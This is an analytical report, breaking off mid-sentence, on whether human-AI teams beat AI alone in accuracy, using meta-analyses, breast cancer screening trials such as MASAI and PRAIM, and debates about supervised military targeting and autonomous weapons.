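# Whether human-AI teams beat AI alone: evidence from medicine, security screening and aviation, and what it implies for weapons targeting

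## The claim about supervised targeting and the comparison that would test it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose the people and objects they will attack, carry out the attacks and assess the results. Armed forces can use AI in this process in two main forms. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision support system filters sensor data, flags objects or recommends targets, and a person decides what to do with the output. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that an attack can follow immediately if an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, while the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it.

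Many defence writers favour supervised targeting, in which AI finds or proposes targets and a person approves each attack or can stop it. Some claim that it is more accurate than both unaided soldiers and autonomous weapons. If so, armed forces do not have to trade accuracy for human control. But if supervised targeting is no more accurate than autonomous weapons, the case for keeping the person has to rest on other grounds, such as moral responsibility or protection against rare and catastrophic failures.

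### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He calls the idea "centaur warfighting", after centaur chess, in which a person and a chess program play as one side. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), he wrote that human-machine teams already outplay everyone else at chess and "will be the best in combat as well". In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he called teaming "a better approach than using humans or autonomous systems alone". He had already explained his reasoning in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015). He argues that automation is fast and precise in the conditions its designers planned for but can fail badly outside them, while people are slower and less exact but can adapt to situations that nobody foresaw. An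 armed force that combines them, in his view, could have the precision without losing the flexibility.

The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* repeats the chess comparison and applies it to war planning. Sparrow and Henschke call Scharre's vision influential, though they expect future teams to put people under the command of AI.

Officials tend to say something slightly different, and none of the three statements below compares a supervised system with the same system running unsupervised. In March 2026 the defence technology news site DefenseScoop reported on a video about the war with Iran by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. Cooper said that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He compared the tools with the military's own earlier methods, saying that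 work that used to take hours or days now takes seconds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) uses a different measure, the ability to outperform an opponent. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the ministry committed to using AI to augment its service personnel, which makes the person the baseline.

Chess does supply that comparison. Breaking Defense (2015) reported that Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, liked to cite a tournament in which two amateurs with three PCs beat a field of supercomputers and grandmasters. But this is one tournament in a game with fixed rules and no hidden pieces. Scharre also warned, in a footnote to the analogy, that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He expected the same to become true of longer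 time limits as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. Chess engines have improved a great deal since then, and a human partner is now more likely to hurt than help.

Scharre was more guarded in a later interview, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He thought AI could probably become better than people at seeing whether a figure in a dark alley holds a rifle or a rake. Judging whether a person with a rifle is a combatant is harder, since civilians in some areas carry rifles against bandits, and he would be cautious about giving that judgement to AI. He also thought human control of warfare would probably be valuable even if AI became cognitively better than people. That may well be a good reason for supervision, but no measurement of accuracy could confirm or refute it.

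### Two comparisons inside one claim

A full test of the accuracy claim compares the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same or comparable cases. The result is augmentation if the team does better than the human alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone. Scharre's sentence about humans or autonomous systems alone is a claim of synergy, while Cooper's remarks, taken at face value, amount to a claim of augmentation.

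The distinction matters only where the AI is better than the person, because a team that beats a person who is better than the AI has also beaten the AI. Where the AI is better, a team can do much better than the person and still do worse than the AI alone. Pooled experiments show that teams usually beat the human but not the better of the two partners. The AI could easily be the better partner in at least part of targeting. Scharre wrote in 2016 that automating a weapon's operation might make it far more accurate than a human operator could, and the rifle and the rake are an example of this.

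People nevertheless often mistake evidence of augmentation for evidence of synergy. The most common reason is that organisations have only humans doing the work before they buy an AI system, so buyers and researchers use human performance as the baseline. One example is Project Maven, the US military programme that applies machine learning to drone footage. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, described Maven as the clearest available example of automated target recognition that improves accuracy and reduces analyst error. A reduction in analyst error is an improvement over analysts working alone, but it does not show how accurate Maven's detections would have been without analyst review.

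Practical and ethical limits also keep the AI-alone arm out of many studies. Few hospitals would let software clear patients by itself for an experiment, and nobody would release a weapon over a populated area to measure how often it erred. But researchers can still score the AI alone, without letting it act alone, if the system stores its outputs before a person sees them and someone later establishes the truth about each case.

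Whether a human-AI team beats either partner alone has to be measured, even if the two have different strengths. The UK Ministry of Defence's *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024) assigns complex analytical problems to AI and uncertainty to human intuition and experience. In medicine, Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* makes the related point that an AI with a better average record than a radiologist will still make some mistakes that people would not. Both observations are plausible, and they show that a team could do better than either partner. To do so, the person has to recognise which of the AI's outputs are mistakes and leave the others alone.

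### What counts as accurate

A detector can miss something real or flag something that is not there, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. Sensitivity is the share of real positives (cancers, threats, targets) that the detector finds. Specificity is the share of negatives that it clears. In targeting, low sensitivity means that enemy forces escape notice, and low specificity means that civilians or friendly troops end up on the target list.

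Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real positives. For a commander, it is the share of proposed targets that are real targets. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all cases that are real positives. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 1,000 objects. If 500 of them are targets, it flags 450 targets and 50 other objects, and its positive predictive value is 90%. If only 10 are targets, the same detector flags 9 targets and 99 other objects, and the value drops to about 8%. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide at such low prevalence, because a system that flagged nothing would be right about 99% of the objects.

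### Ways of putting a person and an AI together

Supervision covers several working arrangements, and a result from one may not hold for another. In the simplest, a person weighs the AI's advice before deciding. In another, the person and the AI each assess the case, and if they disagree or either flags a problem, a further human decision, called arbitration, can settle the matter. In triage, an AI score determines which cases get human attention and how much. If the lowest-scoring cases get none, the AI is in effect working alone on them.

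The remaining arrangements, human approval and human veto, are the most relevant to weapons. Under human approval, the system proposes a specific action and waits for a person to approve it. Scharre's example is C-RAM, a US system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars identify and track incoming rounds, and its software marks off sectors around friendly aircraft where it will not fire. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before authorising the engagement. Under human veto, the system acts unless a person stops it. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that have defensive systems with this mode, for attacks that arrive too fast for a person to approve each engagement.

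Under approval or veto, the person can only cancel targets that the system proposes. Advice and double reading do not necessarily have this limitation. Compared with the AI alone, cancelling can raise specificity by removing false targets, but it cannot raise sensitivity, because targets the system misses never reach the person. Each mistaken cancellation lowers sensitivity.

Military writers usually classify these arrangements by whether a human is in the loop (directly involved in the decision), on the loop (overseeing a process that runs by itself) or out of the loop (absent). DiNapoli (2026) objects in *The End of the Loop* that these terms don't set a minimum for how much the person must contribute, and that the answer depends on which process one considers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping speed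 and distance. A more practical test is what happens when the person does nothing. The attack doesn't happen if it needs the person's approval, but it goes ahead if the person only has a veto.

The time allowed for a decision also matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defences, because it expects operators with less time to approve engagements without judging them. In Scharre's footnote, the chess player had already stopped adding anything at 30 to 60 seconds, far longer than five seconds. Authorising an attack is a different task from choosing a chess move, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a rule can guarantee a human decision without making it useful.

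### Counting overrides

For questions with a yes-or-no answer, there is a simple way to work out whether the person improves on the AI. An override is a case in which the person rejects the AI's output. It is a helpful override if the output was wrong and a harmful override if the output was right. If the team's answer stands whenever the person and the AI agree, then all the difference between the team and the AI alone comes from overrides:

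Team's correct answers = AI's correct answers + helpful overrides − harmful overrides

The team therefore beats the AI alone only if helpful overrides outnumber harmful ones. An invented example with 100 cases shows how this works.

| Who would be right, working alone | Cases | Team gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 75 | 75 |
| Only the AI | 15 | 10 |
| Only the human | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
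| Total | 100 | 88 |

Of 100 cases, the AI and the human are both right on 75, only the AI is right on 15, and only the human is right on 5. The AI alone therefore scores 90 and the human alone scores 80. The team follows the AI on 10 of the 15 cases where only the AI is right, so it makes 5 harmful overrides. It follows the human on 3 of the 5 cases where only the human is right, so it makes 3 helpful overrides and scores 90 + 3 − 5 = 88. A study that compared this team only with the human alone would correctly report an eight-point improvement, but it would not show that supervision lowered the AI's score by two points. Perfect choices on all 20 disagreements would raise the team's score to 95, the highest it can reach, because both partners agree on the wrong answer in the other 5 cases.

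The person in this example rejects the AI's output in 60% of the disagreements where it is wrong and 33% of those where it is right, so their doubts carry some information. But the AI is right in three times as many disagreements as the person. To improve on the AI alone, the person would have to reject its wrong outputs at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones, and they do so at only 1.8 times the rate. The required ratio rises as the AI becomes better relative to the person. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) urges that analysts must know when to question machine recommendations, and exceeding this ratio is roughly what that would require.

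Two opposite failures keep teams below their ceiling. Automation bias is accepting an automated output without enough checking, which includes failing to act because the system gave no warning. Under-reliance is giving an AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology Without Replacing Radiologists* describes both among physicians, who may rely on AI too much or dismiss it when they should not. In the table, automation bias would explain the 2 cases where the team followed the AI into an error that the human alone would have avoided, and under-reliance would explain the 5 harmful overrides. Blanchard and Bruun worry that automation bias can reduce the person to a passive approver of recommendations. With the table's numbers, a person who approved every recommendation would score 90, two points more than one who reviewed them conscientiously.

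This kind of count is rarely possible with stories about supervision. Scharre tells of an American F-15E crew who launched a remotely steered weapon in 1999 at coordinates in Serbia that were supposed to hold a mobile radar. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The officer was right, and having a person there clearly helped. But an officer who mistakenly breaks off an attack on a real radar makes a much less memorable story, so a collection of successful interventions will tend to make human intervention look better than it is.

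The formula has limits too. With more than two possible answers, a person can replace one wrong answer with another without changing the score. If a case goes to arbitration even when the person and the AI agree, the team can correct shared errors and exceed the ceiling, or overturn answers that both had right. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although killing a family is far worse than missing a truck.

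Most importantly for targeting, the result depends on which cases are counted. Scharre's argument is about unfamiliar conditions, so suppose we add another 100 cases from a setting unlike the AI's training data. Both partners are right on 60, only the AI on 6, only the human on 20 and neither on 14. The AI's score falls to 66, while the human's stays at 80. With the same habits as before, the person makes 12 helpful overrides and 2 harmful ones, so the team scores 76. The team now does worse than the human alone, whereas in the familiar setting it did worse than the AI alone. Yet across all 200 cases the team gets 164 right, against 160 for the human and 156 for the AI. A team can therefore show synergy across a mixture of conditions without showing it in any one of them, and a trial that draws all its cases from familiar conditions would not detect it.

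## Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have published two about people working with AI, and both have the same main result. On average, the team does better than the human alone (augmentation) but worse than the better of the two partners, so synergy, where the team beats both, is uncommon. This counts against any general claim that human-AI teams are the most accurate option. But results vary widely between tasks, and some favour supervision.

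### How the 2024 analysis worked

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74. A paper qualified only if it reported an original experiment that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the team, and gave enough detail about the number of participants and the spread of their scores. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments. Many of these tested several versions of a system or scored performance in several ways, so the analysis includes 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

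The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g to compare them. Hedges' g is the team's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a team that scores 5 points above the baseline has a g of +0.5. Researchers conventionally call values around 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard deviation varies between experiments, so the same g can mean a gap of 2 points in one and 10 in another.

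### What it found

The average team had a g of +0.64 against the human alone and −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) against whichever partner had the better average score. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over the human, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner.

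The table shows how the results vary. Asterisks mark figures whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Group of comparisons | Number | Team against the better partner | Team against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23* | +0.30 |
| AI better than the human | 249 | −0.54* | −0.53* |
| Human better than the AI | 121 | +0.46* | +2.20* |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27* | +0.22 |
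| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +1.07* |
| Tasks with two possible answers | 132 | −0.53* | −0.17 |
| Tasks using images | 164 | +0.07 | +0.69* |

The last column is the most relevant to the choice between running a system with supervision and running it without. Its overall figure, +0.30, is not significantly different from zero, and it averages two opposite results. Adding a person helped a great deal when the AI was weaker than the person, but made the results worse when the AI was stronger. If AI already identifies targets better than soldiers do, then having a soldier check its output to improve accuracy falls into the second case, in which the average team did worse than the AI alone.

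Target recognition belongs to two of the groups in the table, and teams' results differed between them. Recognising a target involves images, and teams working with images did about as well as the better partner and clearly better than the AI alone. Approving a target is also a choice between two answers, and on such tasks teams fell well short of the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so their figures do not show how teams do on yes-or-no questions about images.

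Where teams did worse than the AI alone on yes-or-no questions, people must have overridden more correct AI answers than wrong ones. Automation bias alone cannot explain these losses, because a person who accepts every AI answer is exactly as accurate as the AI.

### Hotel reviews and birds

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) reports the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface and participant pool. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, humans alone 55% and teams 69%. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time at identifying birds in photographs, but humans alone scored 81% and teams 90%.

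Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. The bird identifiers could recognise many of the AI's mistakes. The people reading hotel reviews did little better than chance on their own, so they had little basis for rejecting any particular answer from the AI.

A rough calculation supports this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews and 36 of every 100 bird images. To produce the reported team scores, people would have had to choose the right answer in about 60% of those hotel cases and 86% of the bird cases. If they had always chosen the AI's answer on the hotel reviews, they would have been right in 69% of those cases.

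The explanation is still a hypothesis. The two tasks differ in other ways besides whether people or the AI are better at them, and each arm had only 22 to 25 participants, so the four-point loss on hotel reviews could be partly due to chance. A large AI advantage may also make people less likely to correct the AI's errors, a "dominance trap" that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes in clinical studies.

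### The 2026 update

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) studied people working with generative AI, which includes large language models and image generators. AI agents carry out the meta-analysis by searching for papers, deciding which qualify, extracting the numbers and adding new experiments as they come out. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier analysis. On average, teams did better than the human alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

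The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments because the update, unlike the 2024 analysis, included papers that did not test AI alone. More than nine in ten of its effect sizes therefore cannot be used to measure synergy. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The automated extraction seems reasonably reliable. A second AI agent, built on another developer's model, found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers, but this was a small check.

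Teams did better against both baselines when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. In the 2024 analysis, such teams had also outperformed the better partner, by an average of 0.22, but the result was not significant and came from only four effect sizes in three experiments. In one of these, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), the AI estimated how well a person would classify each image, kept the images it was more likely to get right, and passed the rest to the person. Together they classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for the human alone. In another, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on the features it used to assess a patient, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. In the third, however, people who edited AI-written summaries produced slightly worse summaries than people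 who wrote their own.

In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference to how teams compared with either the human alone or the better partner alone. In the update, teams that received explanations improved more on the human alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain over the better partner. Explanations may help people use the AI better without helping the team outperform the AI alone.

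The older analysis, from 2024, is the closer match for recognising targets in images because it includes many image classifiers, while the update excludes simple predictive models. Results in the 2024 analysis improved from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. The improvement could mean that researchers had learned to design better teams, but the −0.35 in the more recent generative AI experiments is a reason not to assume that the trend continued.

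### How far the averages can be trusted

Neither average is a good prediction for a particular system. When teams are compared with the better partner, differences between experiments beyond sampling error account for 97.7% of the variation in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the update. In the 2024 analysis, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. The team scored above the better partner in 44% of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. Synergy in some form of supervised targeting would therefore not be surprising, but nobody should assume it without measuring it.

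The experiments also cover only some forms of human supervision. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. This is close to a decision support system that advises a commander, and much less like a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it or a system that decides easy cases by itself. Most of the tasks were laboratory tasks, often done by paid online workers, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have chosen tasks and working arrangements unlike those in practical use.

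The differences between groups of experiments are not causal findings either. Nobody randomly assigned experiments to have a strong AI or a division of labour, so experiments that share one of these features may also share others. The update describes its comparisons as exploratory and does not correct for their number.

Another objection is that average performance does not capture rare errors. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of the 2024 paper argued that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions because algorithms might fail badly in unusual cases. The authors agreed in part and added a passage saying that a person may be worth including, even alongside a more accurate AI, if the person reduces the number of rare but very harmful errors.

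This is a good reason not to treat a loss in average accuracy as a decisive argument against supervision. But it does not show that people catch such errors, and most of the experiments were far too short to test whether they do. Some used as few as 15 images, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases would hardly ever appear in them.

Scharre expects people to be most useful in unfamiliar cases. According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested teams on three tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data, and the teams did not beat the AI alone. Three tasks are too few to refute Scharre's argument, but people evidently do not always help with unfamiliar cases.

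### Whether the baseline is fair

Comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher makes the team look worse, on average, than it is. If the human and the AI are equally good, chance will still put one of them ahead in any one experiment, and the analysis will use that partner's score, which is on average too high, as the baseline.

The bias depends on how precisely each experiment measures the partners. If they are equally good and both scores have the same independent, normally distributed error, the higher score is too high by about 0.56 standard errors on average. With 24 participants in an arm, one standard error is about 0.20 standard deviations, so the bias in g is about −0.12. If only the human's score has error, the bias is about −0.08. The bias shrinks as the true gap between the partners grows, because chance then rarely changes which one scores higher.

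For experiments of this size, the bias could explain part of the average loss of 0.23, though probably not most of it. It is much too small to explain the loss of 0.54 where the AI was the better partner. Neither meta-analysis lists the bias as a limitation, and none of the reviewers for Nature Human Behaviour raised it. Comparing teams with the AI alone across all 370 effect sizes avoids the bias because it fixes the baseline in advance.

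The baseline can also be too low because it uses the average human, and some people are better than the AI even when the average person is not. If these people ignore the AI while everyone else copies it, the average team will beat both the average human and the AI, even though no team has beaten its own stronger member. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in an experiment that found synergy.

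In their experiment, 69 participants in a classroom played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Each participant played up to three games, with a different form of AI support in each. When people decided with advice from a conventional stock-control formula, they scored an average of 0.466. When they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning, they scored 0.534. The language model, using the formula without a human, scored 0.482. The better of the human and the AI in each game averaged 0.484, so the team scored about 10% higher than that baseline.

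The "human alone" in this comparison already had the formula's advice. That probably makes the test harder for the team, since unaided people would be likely to do worse, but the experiment had no unaided group to check this. When Baek and colleagues instead compared each person's team result with the better of that person and the AI alone, the average advantage was 0.048 in one game, −0.012 in another and 0.022 in the third. Only the first was clearly above zero. They calculated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the game, did better with the AI than either would have done alone. The synergy was therefore less general than the overall result suggests.

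The experiment also shows why the person's degree of control can matter. In a third arrangement, the language model placed the orders and participants could guide it every four rounds. This arrangement scored 0.464, no better than the model alone. The people who approved or changed each order could respond to specific mistakes. For example, when a shipment never arrived and the model failed to notice, they often ordered more.

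### Practice and feedback

Participants in the inventory game could see the results of their orders as they played, but most people in the studies covered by the 2024 meta-analysis had no comparable way to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the meta-analysis's 74 papers to see whether participants had practice or were shown the correct answers. The typical study had one session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with outcome feedback.

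The average g against the better partner was +0.12 when people received feedback and −0.17 when they did not. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The gap is larger among studies in which the AI explained its outputs, where g averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany correct answers. Without it, they may be unable to tell a good explanation from a persuasive but mistaken one.

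If this is right, the meta-analyses underestimate what experienced teams can do, since a radiologist or an intelligence analyst handles far more than 30 cases with a system. But experience helps only if people see how their decisions turned out, and Berger and colleagues caution that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. The positive result for feedback with explanations also comes from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the 74 papers compared otherwise identical teams with and without feedback.

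## Breast screening trials of AI support

Breast screening is a better setting for testing human-AI teams than the short experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, because specialists work with AI for months on real patients and cancer registries record many of the tumours the specialists miss. In the largest randomised trial, radiologists with AI support did better than pairs of radiologists without it, but the trial did not test the AI alone.

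European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because each misses some cancers that the other sees. In Germany, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the two read independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. This takes a lot of work to find few cancers, about 6 per 1,000 women screened in the German programme, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

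### How MASAI changed the reading

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

1. A commercial AI system, Transpara, gives each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Its calibration puts roughly a tenth of exams at each score.
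2. Exams that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those that score 10 go to two. In the trial, 7.2% of exams scored 10.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start but reads the images before switching on the AI's marks, which highlight suspicious areas in exams that score 8 or more.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% or so of exams with the highest scores, the instruction was to recall unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

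Sixteen radiologists read all the exams. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's exams to read, so differences in reader skill between groups are unlikely to explain the results.

Screening detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 262 among 52,872 in the control group. False positives were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI support, 44% fewer than the 109,692 made without it.

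### Interval cancers and sensitivity

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not by itself prove that screening has improved. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

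Better reading can reduce interval cancers but not eliminate them, because some are visible on the earlier mammogram and others grow later. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening exams that preceded 46 interval cancers. They judged that readers had missed 17% of the cancers, that 41% had left no visible sign, and that the rest fell in between.

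Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support was non-inferior because the upper limit of 1.18 ruled out a 20% increase, the margin set before the trial. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) presented the result as a 12% reduction. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately called the reduction nonsignificant.

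The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

- AI-supported: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This measure can rise even if screening prevents no interval cancers. A slow-growing tumour that would have stayed hidden for more than two years adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction if the radiologist finds it, but isn't counted if the radiologist misses it.

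Something like this probably happened in MASAI. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 65 higher. Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of tumours, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. If AI support had found those 65 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 327 / (327 + 93), or 77.9%.

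The extra cancers varied in how aggressive they were. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But the AI-supported group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, a type with a poor prognosis, compared with 6 in the control group. If AI support mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer of them. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto that the team plans to check this (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

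### PRAIM and other population studies

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every exam. The AI, made by Vara, tagged the least suspicious exams as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

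The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI software, and some used it for exams tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, so the control group had a larger share of suspicious exams. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given their AI tag and their readers. After this correction, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The uncorrected rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the estimated increase depends on the correction.

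Since November 2021, AI has determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in Denmark's Capital Region, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the results before and after the change. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by letting AI clear low-risk exams without a radiologist reading them. The researchers applied both this procedure and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 exams, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

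| Study | Type of comparison | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without | Radiologists' readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% | 44% fewer |
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% | Double reading kept |
| Capital Region of Denmark | Before and after | 8.2 and 7.0 | About 20% fewer with AI | 34% fewer |
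| AITIC | Both methods on each exam | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% | 64% fewer |

Detection rose by similar amounts in all four studies, by 1.0 to 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The effect on recalls varied more. In AITIC, recalls rose by 14.8% in relative terms, well above the study's preset non-inferiority limit of 5%.

The value of detecting the extra cancers is also less certain outside MASAI. More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were in situ, meaning they were still confined to where they began and may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues left interval cancers to a later follow-up. AITIC's design does not allow a comparison of interval cancers between the two procedures, because every woman had both.

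### Triage and advice

In MASAI, the AI triaged exams by choosing which ones got a second reader, and it advised readers through the risk score and the marks. Almost all of the reduction in workload came from triage, because more than nine in ten exams had one initial reader instead of two.

The extra cancers are harder to attribute to triage. Removing a second reader gives a programme fewer chances to notice a tumour, so the AI's advice probably made up for that loss and produced the gain as well. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring exams and common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. Triage may have helped indirectly by leaving radiologists more attention for difficult cases.

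PRAIM gives a more direct estimate of how much the AI's advice contributed. The safety net appeared in 2,233 exams, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077. These changes led to 204 of the AI group's 1,679 cancer diagnoses. If radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204, as Eisemann and colleagues believe, the alerts raised detection by about 14%, which is most of the estimated gain. The contribution may be smaller, because the other radiologist might have noticed some of these cancers.

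Advice without triage has a mixed record. Computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas, was approved in the United States in 1998. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, it cost more than $400 million a year, yet a study by Lehman and colleagues found no evidence that it significantly improved screening. Modern AI seems to give better advice. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) describes adding AI decision support to double reading in Córdoba. Hernström and colleagues report that, for standard mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 compared with matched earlier patients, while recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, where AI replaced one reader, detection rose by only 4%.

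None of these studies varied triage and advice separately, so we can only infer how much each contributed. Advice probably accounts for most of the extra cancers found, and triage for the reduced workload.

### The missing AI-alone arm

MASAI shows augmentation at the level of a screening programme. In most cases, one radiologist with AI replaced two without it, and the programme found more cancers with the same specificity. But the trial cannot show synergy, because it had no AI-only group. The other three studies also lacked one. In AITIC, AI handled low-risk exams alone, but radiologists read all the others.

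The gap matters more because it is no longer safe to assume that radiologists are clearly better than AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first of the two human readers on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and the human 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

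One retrospective study did compare all three arms. Leibig and colleagues used past German exams to test an arrangement in which AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results:

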